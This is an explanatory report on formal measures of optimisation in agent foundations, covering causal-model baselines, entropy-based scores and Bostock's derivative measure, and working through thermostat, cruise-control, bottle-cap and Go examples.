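# Measuring optimisation on causal models, in deterministic and uncertain systems

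## What is measured, and the causal model it is measured on

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, optimisation happens when one part of a system steers another part towards some outcomes and away from others. A chess program does this, and a thermostat does it to a lesser degree. Several researchers have tried to quantify this steering. Many of their proposals compare a system in which the agent responds to its surroundings with a version in which it doesn't.

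The thermostat is the easiest case to analyse. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a house where the outside air stays at 50°F all day. At six in the morning the thermostat setting rises from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace heats the room to 65°F, then switches off and on to keep it there. The room's temperature depends on the balance between the heat the furnace supplies and the heat that leaks out through the walls and roof, at a rate that depends on the weather. Both the thermostat and the weather therefore affect the temperature, though it seems natural to say that the thermostat, and not the weather, determines it.

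So the statement has to be about what would happen if things were different. If the morning had been ten degrees colder, the furnace would have run for longer and the room would still have been near 65°F. If someone had turned the dial to 60°F, the room would have gone to 60°F. The claim about the cold morning fails on any day when the house loses heat faster than the furnace can supply it. A single thermometer reading can't confirm either claim, because on a mild day the room may be at 65°F even if the furnace is broken.

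### Reaching a target and resisting disturbance

The word optimisation covers both bringing an outcome to a target and making the outcome insensitive to disturbances. A working thermostat does both, which makes them easy to confuse. Control engineers distinguish them by calling a system that follows a changing command a tracking or servo system, and one that holds an output steady against unknown disturbances a regulator. The textbook chapter also gives an example, a car's cruise control, in which one occurs without the other.

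In its simplified model, the car's speed in miles per hour is 10 times the throttle angle in degrees, minus 5 times the slope of the road in per cent. The driver wants to go 65 mph. An open-loop controller, which works without using the speedometer, keeps the throttle at 6.5 degrees. The car then goes exactly 65 mph on a level road, but only 60 on a 1% slope and 55 on a 2% slope, because the controller does nothing to compensate for hills.

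A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle at ten times the shortfall from 65. Solving the two equations together gives

speed = (100/101) × 65 − (5/101) × slope.

A 1% hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5, a reduction by a factor of 101. But on a level road the car travels at 64.36 mph, and it would need a 13% downhill to reach 65. The shortfall is small, and engineers usually correct it by setting the reference slightly high. A clearer example, worked out for this report, is the same controller given a reference of 40 mph by mistake. The car then holds 39.6 mph on the flat, far from the 65 mph the driver wanted, but it still loses only 0.05 mph for each 1% of slope, the same as before.

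Definitions of optimisation differ in which of these they emphasise. Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* describes an earlier proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a process optimises when some part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and was unlikely to arise spontaneously. This definition emphasises the target and leads to the rank-based measure of optimisation power. Flint focuses mainly on robustness, defining an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. The program will still converge to the same answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running.

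Robustness alone also has an awkward case. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, gives the example of a bottle of water. The cap keeps the water in the bottle through all sorts of knocks, when it could otherwise end up anywhere, yet few people would call a bottle cap an optimiser.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

Evaluating claims about what would have happened requires a causal model. The model consists of variables and, for each variable that depends on others in the model, an equation that computes it from its direct causes. The model's graph has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. Variables with equations are called endogenous, and the rest, whose values come from outside the model, are called exogenous.

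Three variables are enough for most of what follows. P, for past, is the disturbance or starting condition. A is what the agent does, and F, for future, is the outcome. The arrows run from P to A, from P to F and from A to F. In the house, P could be the temperature of the room at noon, A the heat that the furnace supplies over the next hour, and F the temperature at one o'clock. Without the arrow from P to A, the graph would describe an open-loop controller, such as a furnace on a timer.

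The ordinary description of a thermostat contains a loop, because the temperature affects the furnace and the furnace affects the temperature. The usual causal models don't allow loops. Splitting the temperature into an earlier variable and a later one removes the loop, but the choice of where to split is somewhat arbitrary.

An intervention sets a variable by overriding its usual causes, and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To model an intervention that sets the flame to low, the modeller replaces the flame's equation with "flame = low"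 and recomputes. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because changing the flame affects only what the flame causes, not what causes the flame. An intervention may also replace a variable's equation with a new equation rather than a fixed value, so that the variable responds to its causes differently or stops responding to them.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a case that someone has already observed, and answering it takes an additional step. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues give an example in *Causality*. Rain has a probability of 30%, the sprinkler runs whenever it isn't raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If someone disables the sprinkler and we know nothing else about the day, the grass will be green with probability 30%, the chance of rain. Now suppose an observer has seen the sprinkler running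 and the grass green, and asks whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. The sprinkler never runs in the rain, so the observer first lowers the probability of rain from 30% to zero. With no rain and the sprinkler off, the probability of green grass is also zero.

The intervention is the same in both cases, but the answers differ because the counterfactual keeps the background conditions of the actual day. How much an agent changed one particular outcome is a counterfactual question.

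### An agent that goes 80% of the way

J Bostock, who has proposed a measure of optimisation for deterministic systems, uses a very small example in *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions*. An agent pushes a quantity 80% of the way towards zero. In equations:

A = −0.8P

F = P + A

When the agent responds, F is therefore 0.2P. An intervention removes the response by replacing the equation for A with a constant, here zero.

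| | A with the response | F with the response | F with A held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 10 | −8 | 2 | 10 |
| P = 20 | −16 | 4 | 20 |
| Change in F | | 2 | 10 |

Both senses of optimisation appear in these numbers. F ends up nearer to zero when the agent responds, at 2 instead of 10 or at 4 instead of 20. F also changes less when P changes. Ten extra units of P add 2 to F with the response and 10 without it. Bostock's measure, Op, starts from the ratio of these two changes, 2 to 10.

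In this model, the constant at which A is held matters a great deal for distance to the target but makes no difference to sensitivity. Holding A at −8 instead of 0 would give F = 2 and F = 12. The gap is still 10, so the agent still appears to cut the effect of P by a factor of five. But at P = 10 the agent no longer seems to have brought F closer to zero, since F is 2 either way. The constant doesn't affect sensitivity here because P and A are added together. If F were P multiplied by A, it would.

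An agent with a misplaced target would also leave the sensitivity unchanged, as in the 40 mph cruise control example. With A = 100 − 0.8P, the outcomes are 102 and 104, again 2 apart.

### Entropy and mutual information

Sometimes we know only a probability distribution for P, not its value. In the running example, this distribution has a standard deviation of 10. The response reduces every deviation to a fifth of its size, so F has a standard deviation of 2 with the response and 10 with A held constant. Standard deviation would work as a measure of spread here, but it can only be calculated for outcomes on a numerical scale, while Shannon entropy can be calculated from the probabilities of any outcomes.

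If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. A room that is equally likely to be hot, warm or cold has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a room that is certain to be warm has an entropy of 0. The choice of unit only changes the scale, but it is easy to mistake a figure in one unit for a figure in the other.

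Entropy is harder to apply to continuous quantities such as temperature. The usual continuous version, differential entropy, replaces the probabilities with a density and the sum with an integral. For a quantity spread evenly over a range of width w, it equals log₂ w. A temperature spread evenly over 8 °C has a differential entropy of 3 bits, but one spread evenly over 0.5 °C has −1 bit, which can't be an amount of uncertainty in any ordinary sense. The value also depends on the temperature scale, since the same 0.5 °C range is 0.9 °F wide, which gives −0.15 bits.

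The difference between two such entropies does not depend on the unit of measurement. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has a differential entropy of about log₂ σ + 2.05 bits, which gives 3.05 bits for F with the response and 5.37 bits with A held constant. The difference is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a change of scale adds the same amount to both entropies.

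Bostock makes a related point that one can try to define the entropy of a continuous quantity by dividing its range into steps and taking the ordinary entropy of the step it lands in, but this entropy grows without limit as the steps shrink. Subtracting one such entropy from another removes the growing term.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

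I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X).

If a room is equally likely to be too warm or too cold, and a sensor gets this wrong one time in ten, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the room before the reading and about 0.47 bits on average after it. The mutual information between the room and the reading is the difference, about 0.53 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, even for continuous variables, and it doesn't depend on units, but it can be infinite. This happens in the running example because A = −0.8P exactly, so knowing A to unlimited precision would mean knowing P to unlimited precision. Adding a little noise to the equation for A makes the mutual information finite.

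### Four conditions on a definition

One reason to measure optimisation is concern about AI. The Dovetail page argues that powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimise their environment, and expresses hope for methods that would identify both the target and the strength of a system's optimisation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make a similar case for measuring the extent to which a system pursues goals, and add that the question is also of philosophical interest.

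Shannon turned information from a vague notion into something people could measure in bits, whatever the subject. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether the same could be done for optimisation. They reviewed several candidate measures and found difficulties with each. Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, reports evidence that a theory modelled on Shannon's is not a fruitful direction.

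There is no generally accepted formal definition of an optimising system. According to the Dovetail page, people mostly feel that they know one when they see it. Attempts at a more precise definition keep running into odd cases. One of the oldest is that any system counts as a perfect optimiser if the exact outcome it produces is taken to be its target.

In 2022 Bostock set four conditions on a definition:

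- It should make no reference to a null action or to the optimiser not existing, because these are generally vague notions and different choices of null action give different answers.
- It should not require repeated action. Something that acts only once can still be an optimiser.
- It should not require uncertainty, so that the concept makes sense in a fully deterministic universe.
- It should make no reference to absolute time, to "the state of the universe at time t". Bostock expected this to be the hardest.

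The model with P, A and F already meets some of these. Its agent acts once, and its equations are deterministic until someone puts a distribution on P. The arrows put causes before effects without referring to time, although calling P the past and F the future still relies on time a little. Measures that use entropy or mutual information need probabilities, and Bostock's first attempt in 2022 also had to start from a probability distribution.

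The null action is harder to remove. Holding A at zero, as in the table, is a null action, and for a furnace it obviously means off. A driver's foot on the accelerator has no such setting, because lifting it slows the car and keeping it where it is continues whatever the driver was already doing.

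## What "without the agent" can mean

A measure that compares a system with and without the agent's response needs a baseline to stand for "without", but many agents have no obvious neutral setting. The candidates are the system with the agent removed, doing nothing, acting at random, frozen at what it actually did, or behaving as usual but with its behaviour no longer matched to its surroundings. Different baselines can give completely different results for the same agent.

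### Removing the agent or replacing its action

To remove the agent, the modeller deletes A from the graph and writes a new equation for F without it. In the running example, dropping A from F = P + A leaves F = P, which is the same as setting A to zero. In most systems, the new equation is less obvious. If someone takes a thermostat off the wall, the furnace might stay off or run all day, depending on how they leave the wires. Removing the agent also removes everything it contributed just by being there, whether or not it responded to anything.

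A null action leaves the agent in place and sets A to a fixed value that stands for doing nothing. Someone has to choose that value, and the choice can matter more than the agent does. For example, on a 2% slope, the closed-loop cruise control holds the car at 64.26 mph, 0.74 mph below the 65 mph the driver wants. The table compares this with three null actions, using the same model of the car.

| "Doing nothing" means | Throttle | Speed | Distance from 65 mph | Improvement due to the controller |
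|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot off the pedal | 0° | −10 mph | 75 mph | 101 times, or 6.7 bits |
| Foot where it was on the level | 6.5° | 55 mph | 10 mph | 13.5 times, or 3.8 bits |
| Foot where it was on a 1% slope | 7° | 60 mph | 5 mph | 6.7 times, or 2.8 bits |

The controller is the same in every row, and each null action is a reasonable interpretation of "doing nothing". But the score in the first row, where the modelled car rolls backwards, is more than double the score in the last.

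Measuring sensitivity instead of distance would help here, because all three versions lose 5 mph for every extra 1% of slope. It wouldn't help where the agent's action multiplies the disturbance. Suppose the flow through a valve equals the water pressure times the valve's opening, and a regulator adjusts the opening so that one extra unit of pressure adds only 0.1 to the flow. If the valve were held half open, the extra unit would add 0.5, so the regulator seems to cut the variation by a factor of five. If the valve were held shut, the extra unit would add nothing, so the regulator seems to increase the variation by an infinite factor.

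A random action replaces A with a draw from some probability distribution. This removes the need for a neutral action, but it requires specifying which actions are possible and how likely each is. In the running example with P = 10, the agent brings F to 2. If random actions range evenly from −10 to 10, one in ten brings F at least as close to zero. If they range from −100 to 100, only one in fifty does. The agent looks better with the wider range because more of the alternatives are very bad. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who does nothing looks very skilled compared with one who moves the scalpel at random. There is a long-running dispute over where these probabilities should come from in measures that refer to a target.

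### Keeping the behaviour but not the response

In the frozen-agent baseline, A keeps the value it actually had while P changes, so any difference from the real system comes entirely from the agent's response. This baseline needs no default action or probabilities. Bostock's derivative measure for deterministic systems uses it.

Freezing the action does require an actual history to take the value from, and an equation for F that still makes sense for combinations of P and A that never occur together, such as a furnace running at full power in a heatwave. The frozen action can also make the outcome worse. At P = 10 the agent's action is −8. If P changes to −10 while A stays at −8, F becomes −18, whereas with no action it would be −10. A score based on distance to the target would then credit the agent with avoiding damage that only the baseline causes. Sensitivity avoids this problem in the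 running example, but in the valve system it would still depend on how far open the valve happened to be.

Decorrelating the agent is closer to the random action, except that the probabilities come from the agent's own behaviour. A keeps its usual distribution of values but no longer tracks the actual P, as if a furnace were responding to another day's weather. One way to do this is to feed the agent an independent copy of its input. The modeller needs a joint probability distribution over the agent and the rest of the system.

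This baseline is often worse than having no agent. In the running example, A has a standard deviation of 8, so making it independent of P gives F a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8, compared with 10 if A is held constant. If an agent always does the same thing, decorrelating its action changes nothing. The open-loop cruise control gets the car to exactly the right speed on a level road, but it scores zero against both the frozen and the decorrelated baselines. That score is right for a measure of response, but odd if "optimising" means reaching a target.

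### The three-state thermostat

In the first attempt of 2022, Bostock used decorrelation to avoid choosing a null action. The example has a room that is hot, warm or cold and a thermostat set to high, low or off. Both change at the same moment, each in response to the state the other was in. High makes the room one level warmer, off makes it one level colder, and low leaves it alone. (A hot room can't get hotter, nor a cold one colder.) The thermostat goes to off if the room was hot, low if it was warm and high if it was cold. These rules give the next state for each of the nine combinations:

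| Room now | Thermostat on high | Thermostat on low | Thermostat off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | hot, off | hot, off | warm, off |
| Warm | hot, low | warm, low | cold, low |
| Cold | warm, high | cold, high | cold, high |

Bostock's version of this table gives "warm, low" for a hot room with the thermostat off. That seems to be a slip, since the rules and the later figures require "warm, off".

Now suppose the system starts in one of three states with equal probability: cold with the thermostat on high, warm with it on low, or hot with it off. Each setting is appropriate for the temperature. One step later the room is warm in every case, and the setting is still high, low or off with equal probability. The entropy of the whole system is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

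For the baseline, Bostock keeps the same probabilities for the room and for the thermostat but makes them independent. All nine combinations then have a probability of 1/9, and the table of rules gives the distribution one step later:

| Room next | Thermostat on high | Thermostat on low | Thermostat off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Warm | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Cold | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

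Its entropy is

2 × (2/9) log₂(9/2) + 5 × (1/9) log₂ 9 ≈ 2.7 bits.

The correlation has therefore removed 1.1 bits, and this is Bostock's score for the optimising strength of the starting distribution.

A "smarter" thermostat turns the heating or cooling off just before the room reaches the right temperature. Only two cells of the rules change, so the system now goes to warm and low from cold and high, and from hot and off. All three starting states end there, so the entropy is zero. The decorrelated version ends with probabilities of 3/9 for warm and low, 2/9 each for hot and off and for cold and high, and 1/9 each for hot and low and for cold and low. Its entropy is 2.2 bits, so the score is 2.2, about twice the previous score.

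For both thermostats, the room is certain to be warm on this step if the correlation is kept, and equally likely to be hot, warm or cold if it is removed, a difference of 1.6 bits. The scores differ because Bostock also counts the entropy of the thermostat's setting. That setting affects the next step. The ordinary thermostat may still be on high or off when the room is warm, so one step later the room is again equally likely to be hot, warm or cold. With the smarter thermostat, the room stays warm.

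But when the setting is counted, the thermostat can get the same score without making the temperature any more predictable, as a variation worked out for this report shows. In this variation, the ordinary thermostat starts the wrong way round, on high in a hot room, on low in a warm one and off in a cold one. After one step the room is still hot, warm or cold with equal probability. The three possible combinations of setting and temperature give 1.6 bits and the baseline is still 2.7, so the score is again 1.1. Scoring the room alone would have given 1.6 bits for the sensible start and zero for the reversed one. Bostock's score also treats the thermostat and the room symmetrically, so it can't be used to identify which of them is the agent.

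### Starting without a correlation

The score depends on a starting distribution that someone has to supply, and a well-chosen one accounts for much of the result. In a second post, Bostock therefore started one step earlier, with all nine states equally likely and no correlation between room and thermostat, and let the system's rules create any correlation. The method then compares the resulting state with its decorrelated version, as before.

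Some of the difference exists before the system takes its next step, because decorrelating two variables immediately raises their joint entropy by exactly the mutual information between them. Bostock subtracts this:

adjusted score = (entropy gap after the step) − (entropy gap before it),

where each gap is the entropy of the decorrelated version minus that of the real one. The figures below are rounded after subtracting. Bostock gives those for the smarter thermostat, and the adjusted score for the ordinary one is worked here.

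| Entropy, in bits | Ordinary thermostat | Smarter thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step, real | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Before the step, decorrelated | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| After the step, real | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| After the step, decorrelated | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Unadjusted score | 0 | 1.1 |
| Adjusted score | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The ordinary thermostat loses all of its 1.1 bits. This seems fair, because the system ends up cycling through six states forever, with the room overshooting in both directions, unless it is at warm and low, where it stays. The smarter thermostat's score stays positive but is much smaller than the original 2.2 bits.

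Bostock wanted to remove all uncertainty, so he tried narrower and narrower starting distributions around a single state. As they narrowed, the adjusted score approached half the entropy of the starting distribution. Bostock found this "kind of weird" and moved to a more realistic thermostat, in which temperature and heating are continuous. At each step the temperature falls by a constant k times the thermostat's activity. A small square of possible starting states becomes a rhombus.

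The entropy of such a distribution is hard to estimate and has the usual problems of differential entropy, so Bostock tried replacing each entropy with the logarithm of a variance. The adjusted score was then always zero, and the unadjusted one fluctuated a lot.

The zero can be explained by an argument worked out here. A step that turns squares into rhombuses multiplies every area by the same factor, so it adds the same amount to the entropy of the real distribution and of the decorrelated one, and the gap between them can't change. The same goes for a variance that measures the area the two variables cover. An adjusted score is the change in that gap, so it must be zero, however well the thermostat works. The unadjusted score measures only how correlated the room and thermostat are at that moment, which can rise and fall as each reacts to the other.

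The three-state systems avoid this because their rules send several states to the same one, which no reversible system does. If the laws of physics are reversible, then a closed system described in full detail would always have an adjusted score of zero, and optimisation would show up only in a description that omits some detail.

### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, who gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan was arguing against definitions that say a system optimises something if that thing does much better than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. The cap meets these definitions, though Filan considers it just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

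Removing the cap gives it a high score, and so does replacing its action with a random one, if the cap could then just as well be loose or on the floor. With a null action, the score depends on whether a cap that "does nothing" is on or off. The two baselines that target the response do better, because both give the cap a score of zero. The cap is on whether or not someone knocks the bottle over, so freezing its response changes nothing and there is no correlation to remove.

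This success depends on describing the cap by its position. We could instead let A be the force the cap exerts on the water. A then responds to P, because the cap pushes back harder when the water pushes harder. If we freeze the force at its value for an upright bottle and tip the bottle over, the water pushes the cap out of the way. So with this choice of variable, the cap counts as keeping the water in under both the frozen and decorrelated baselines, even though the bottle is the same.

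Filan himself didn't find the cap example "incredibly compelling", because one can also require that an optimiser be hard to describe more simply, and a cap is easy to describe as a rigid object. His other example is his liver. He'd earn less if it stopped working, and it's hard to think of anything else it could do that would earn him much more. Unlike the cap, the liver is also complicated, but it would be silly to say it is optimising his bank balance.

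Freezing the agent doesn't help with the liver example, because the liver does respond to what its owner eats and drinks. If it stopped adjusting, he would fall ill and his income would suffer. Filan has since said that he counts the liver as an optimiser of its own tasks in the body, but not of its owner's income. So the baseline may correctly show that the liver's response matters, and the mistake would be to treat any outcome that benefits from that response as the liver's goal.

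One reader suggested that both examples work because an optimiser produced them, human designers in one case and evolution in the other, and that the definition picks out things "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan replied that the definition would then also place the Earth's crust downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. He would prefer a definition based on the algorithm inside the system. We can recognise gradient ascent as optimisation without running it, because each iteration improves the objective a little. This is useful if running it might be dangerous.

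Comparison with a baseline can also fail to detect an agent that is clearly optimising. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make a win more likely. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he dies, vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan or scrambling his parts would make his side more likely to win, so he isn't optimising for a win by the definition he was criticising.

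A commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that if Filan really wanted his side to win, not handing over to Shin was a mistake, and if he wanted to win by himself, he was optimising for that. The commenter conceded that this argument works poorly for an agent who is mistaken about the world, and Filan in the story doesn't know that Shin is there. A baseline is hard to define here because changing the agent causes a second change elsewhere. This problem goes away if A stands for the stones that reach the board, since an intervention on A then overrides Shin too, but it remains if A stands for what Filan decides.

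### Asking whether the whole system returns

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* doesn't require a version of the system without the agent. A system counts as optimising if the whole of it, including whatever steers it, moves from a broad range of starting points, called the basin of attraction, to a small target set inside that range, and gets back on course when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

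The bottle cap fails this test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. As for the liver, Flint says that the person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, and needn't have an answer.

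The definition sharply distinguishes Bostock's thermostats. The smarter one reaches the warm and low state from all nine states in at most three steps. With the ordinary one, the system ends up either cycling through six states or staying at warm and low, so the target set contains seven of the nine states. In a discussion of the essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by dividing the size of the target set by the size of the basin, which gives 1/9 for the smarter thermostat and 7/9 for the ordinary one.

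In the same discussion, someone raised an objection that they credited to Ramana Kumar. They asked whether a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle is optimising for a really big black hole, since matter falls in from a wide range of starting points. Flint accepted that it would qualify, as would a large planet that ended up absorbing several small ones close to it. He compared both to the ball rolling downhill, and said that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to hurdles in its path. He concluded that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

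That reply is reasonable if optimisation and agency are separate, but it leaves a very broad category. A critical review posted under *The ground of optimization* points out that the definition is essentially the standard notion of an attractor in dynamical systems theory. It would count pandemics and runaway global warming as optimising systems. According to the review, the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

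Other readers found cases that the definition wrongly excludes. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they'd prefer to go faster. Ranking all configurations instead of picking out targets would fix this, but Flint worried that any system could then look like an optimiser under some ranking. Another reader described a capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which stops pursuing that goal once someone disturbs the pieces. Its target set is the same as its basin, as with the bottle cap. A program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation, rather than by making repeated guesses, has no intermediate guess to disturb.

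The sizes of the two sets also depend on how the system is described. If we add irrelevant variables to the model that each reset to zero after one step, we can make the basin as large as we like while the target set stays the same size.

Without the comparison with an absent agent, there is also no figure for how much the agent contributed. Even measuring the size of a disturbance may require knowing where the agent is. The reader who raised the black hole observed that switching off a powerful AI is a tiny physical change, and that explaining why it is such a large disturbance requires already knowing which part of the system was doing the optimising.

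## Measuring optimisation by derivatives in a deterministic system

Bostock's measure, Op, scores how much an agent's response shrinks the effect of a small disturbance. Calculating it takes three versions of one history: what actually happened, what would have happened with a slightly different P, and what would have happened with the same change in P if the agent had gone on doing exactly what it originally did. In the running example, with P = 10 and a nudge of 1, these are:

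| | P | A | F | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 10 | −8 | 2 | |
| Different P, A responds | 11 | −8.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Different P, A frozen | 11 | −8 | 3 | 1 |

Op is minus the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two changes, so here Op = −ln(0.2/1) = ln 5, or about 1.609 nats (2.32 bits).

A nudge of any size would give the same ratio here, because the equations are linear. Suppose the agent's rule were A = −0.04P² instead. Moving P from 10 to 11 would then give a ratio of 0.16, moving it to 10.1 would give 0.196, and smaller nudges would give ratios ever closer to 0.2. The definition therefore uses derivatives, which are the limits as the nudge shrinks to nothing:

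Op(A;P,F) = −ln | (dF/dP with A responding) / (dF/dP with A frozen) |

Bostock calls the ratio inside the logarithm "Comp". Op is a local measure, so the same agent can score differently in different circumstances. Under the squared rule, the agent's Op is 0.51 at P = 5, 1.61 at P = 10 and −0.34 at P = 30.

A can be a single variable or a set of variables, such as every setting of a thermostat over a day. Freezing A then means keeping each of those variables at its actual value. Op needs only a graph in which causes come before effects, so it comes close to meeting all four conditions that Bostock set in 2022, including the one about time.

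The chain rule shows what the score depends on. When the agent responds, the effect of P on F has two parts:

dF/dP = (direct effect of P on F) + (effect of A on F) × (response of A to P).

Freezing the agent leaves only the first part. If the agent doesn't respond to P, or if nothing it does affects F, the second part is zero, so the two derivatives are equal and Op is zero. A furnace that runs on a timer scores zero however powerful it is, and so does a perfect thermometer that isn't connected to anything.

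### Too little response and too much

If the agent in the running example pushes back by a fraction k of the disturbance, so that A = −kP, then F = (1 − k)P. The derivative of F with respect to P is 1 − k when the agent responds and 1 when it is frozen, so Op = −ln|1 − k|.

| k | F when P = 10 | Op in nats |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4.61 |
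| 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.2 | −2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −20 | −0.69 |

At k = 0 the agent does nothing and scores zero. When k is negative, the agent pushes in the same direction as the disturbance and amplifies it, so its score is negative. At k = 1 the agent cancels the disturbance exactly, and its score is infinite because F no longer depends on P.

The infinite score isn't a mistake, but it makes Op very sensitive to small imperfections. An agent that leaves 1% of a disturbance scores 4.61, and one that leaves 0.1% scores 6.91. The 2.3-nat gap is larger than the whole score of the agent with k = 0.8, though the difference between 1% and 0.1% wouldn't matter in most applications.

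The agent with k = 2 responds more strongly than any in the rows above it, yet it scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. It overshoots so far that each unit of disturbance still moves F by one unit, but in the opposite direction. Zero is a sensible score for how much of the disturbance remains, but it can't show that a part of a system is passive.

Op can also be minus infinity when P affects F only through the agent. For example, turning a thermostat's dial doesn't change the room's temperature if the thermostat is frozen, so the frozen derivative is zero. The sign of Op can therefore help distinguish disturbances that an agent resists from instructions that it carries out.

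### Units, constants and wrong targets

Op does not depend on the units of P or F. If F is measured in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, both derivatives are 1.8 times as large, and the factor cancels in the ratio.

The same holds for scales that stretch some parts of the range more than others, such as F² in place of F. At P = 10, F is 2, so the derivative of F² is 2 × 2 = 4 times that of F. The two derivatives become 0.8 and 4, and their ratio is still 0.2. The ratio doesn't change because the frozen agent keeps its actual behaviour, so both derivatives are taken at the same point, where F is 2. If A were held at zero instead, F would be 10 and the factor for that derivative would be 20. The ratio would then be 0.8/20, or 0.04, and the change of scale alone would double the score from 1.6 to 3.2 nats. The only exceptions are points where the new scale is flat. When F is exactly zero, both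 derivatives of F² are zero and the ratio is undefined.

Constants also drop out of the measure, because their derivatives are zero. An agent that always sets A to −10 scores zero, even though it brings F exactly to zero when P is 10. The closed-loop cruise control scores ln 101, or 4.6 nats, whether someone sets its reference to 65 mph or, by mistake, to 40 mph.

Op therefore measures regulation, not success. Judging whether an agent achieves a given goal requires specifying that goal separately.

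### More than one agent

The logarithm is convenient because the scores of agents that work one after another add up. If one agent removes 80% of a disturbance and a second removes half of what remains, the disturbance shrinks to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of its original size. The agents' scores are 1.61 and 0.69, and the pair's score is their sum, 2.30.

When agents work side by side on the same disturbance, their separate scores don't add up to their joint score, so they can't be read as shares of it. Take F = P + A + B, where A and B each equal −0.4P. Together they leave 20% of the disturbance, so the pair scores ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Freezing A alone leaves 60%, so A scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and B scores the same. The two separate scores add up to 2.20. This is more than 1.61 because each agent is scored with the other still acting, and removing 0.4P is a larger proportional reduction from 0.6P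 than from P.

### A thermostat without limits

Bostock's first test was a thermostat that can heat or cool by any amount. At each step the thermostat's state T records how far the room was above the desired temperature d, and the room's temperature R moves in proportion to the state the thermostat was in:

T(t) = R(t−1) − d

R(t) = R(t−1) − k × T(t−1)

The room started at 35 degrees and the thermostat's state at 10, with d = 25 and k = 0.01, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. P is the room's starting temperature, F is its temperature at some later step, and A is the entire history of the thermostat. Bostock changed the starting temperature by 0.001. The room still converged to 25 degrees when the thermostat could respond, but the 0.001 difference persisted when the thermostat was frozen.

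Bostock reported that Op kept growing with time, was twice as large when k was 0.02, and did not change when he added a sinusoidal variation to the room's temperature, even a "comically large" one. A short derivation in this report explains all three results.

Let r(t) be the difference between the nudged room and the actual one, as a multiple of the original nudge. Subtracting the equations for the two rooms removes d and gives

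r(t) = r(t−1) − k × r(t−2),

with r equal to 1 at the start and after the first step. With the thermostat frozen, r stays at 1 forever. Op at time t is therefore −ln|r(t)|, and the size of the nudge has no effect on it.

For k = 0.01, the solution is close to 1.01 × 0.9899ᵗ, so Op grows by just over 0.01 nats per step and reaches 10.14 after 1,000 steps. For k = 0.02, it reaches 20.61, which is 2.03 times as much. Doubling k would exactly double Op if the thermostat reacted without delay in continuous time, because the nudge would then shrink as e^(−kt) and Op would equal kt.

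The sinusoid is the same in all three histories, so it cancels when one is subtracted from another, as would any outside influence that doesn't depend on the room or the thermostat. Op therefore doesn't measure how well the thermostat counteracts the sinusoid. Even if the room's temperature were swinging by forty degrees, Op would show only that the starting temperature no longer matters.

Bostock found the doubling "almost too good to be true" and later took it as a sign that Op reflects an agent's power. Op increases with the thermostat's strength only while the thermostat is weak, because the thermostat acts on a reading that is one step old and overshoots when it is strong. Op grows fastest at k = 0.25, and at k = 0.5 it grows half as fast on average. At k = 1 the difference r repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, so Op jumps between zero and infinity. Above k = 1, each correction is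 larger than the error it was meant to fix, and the thermostat amplifies the nudge.

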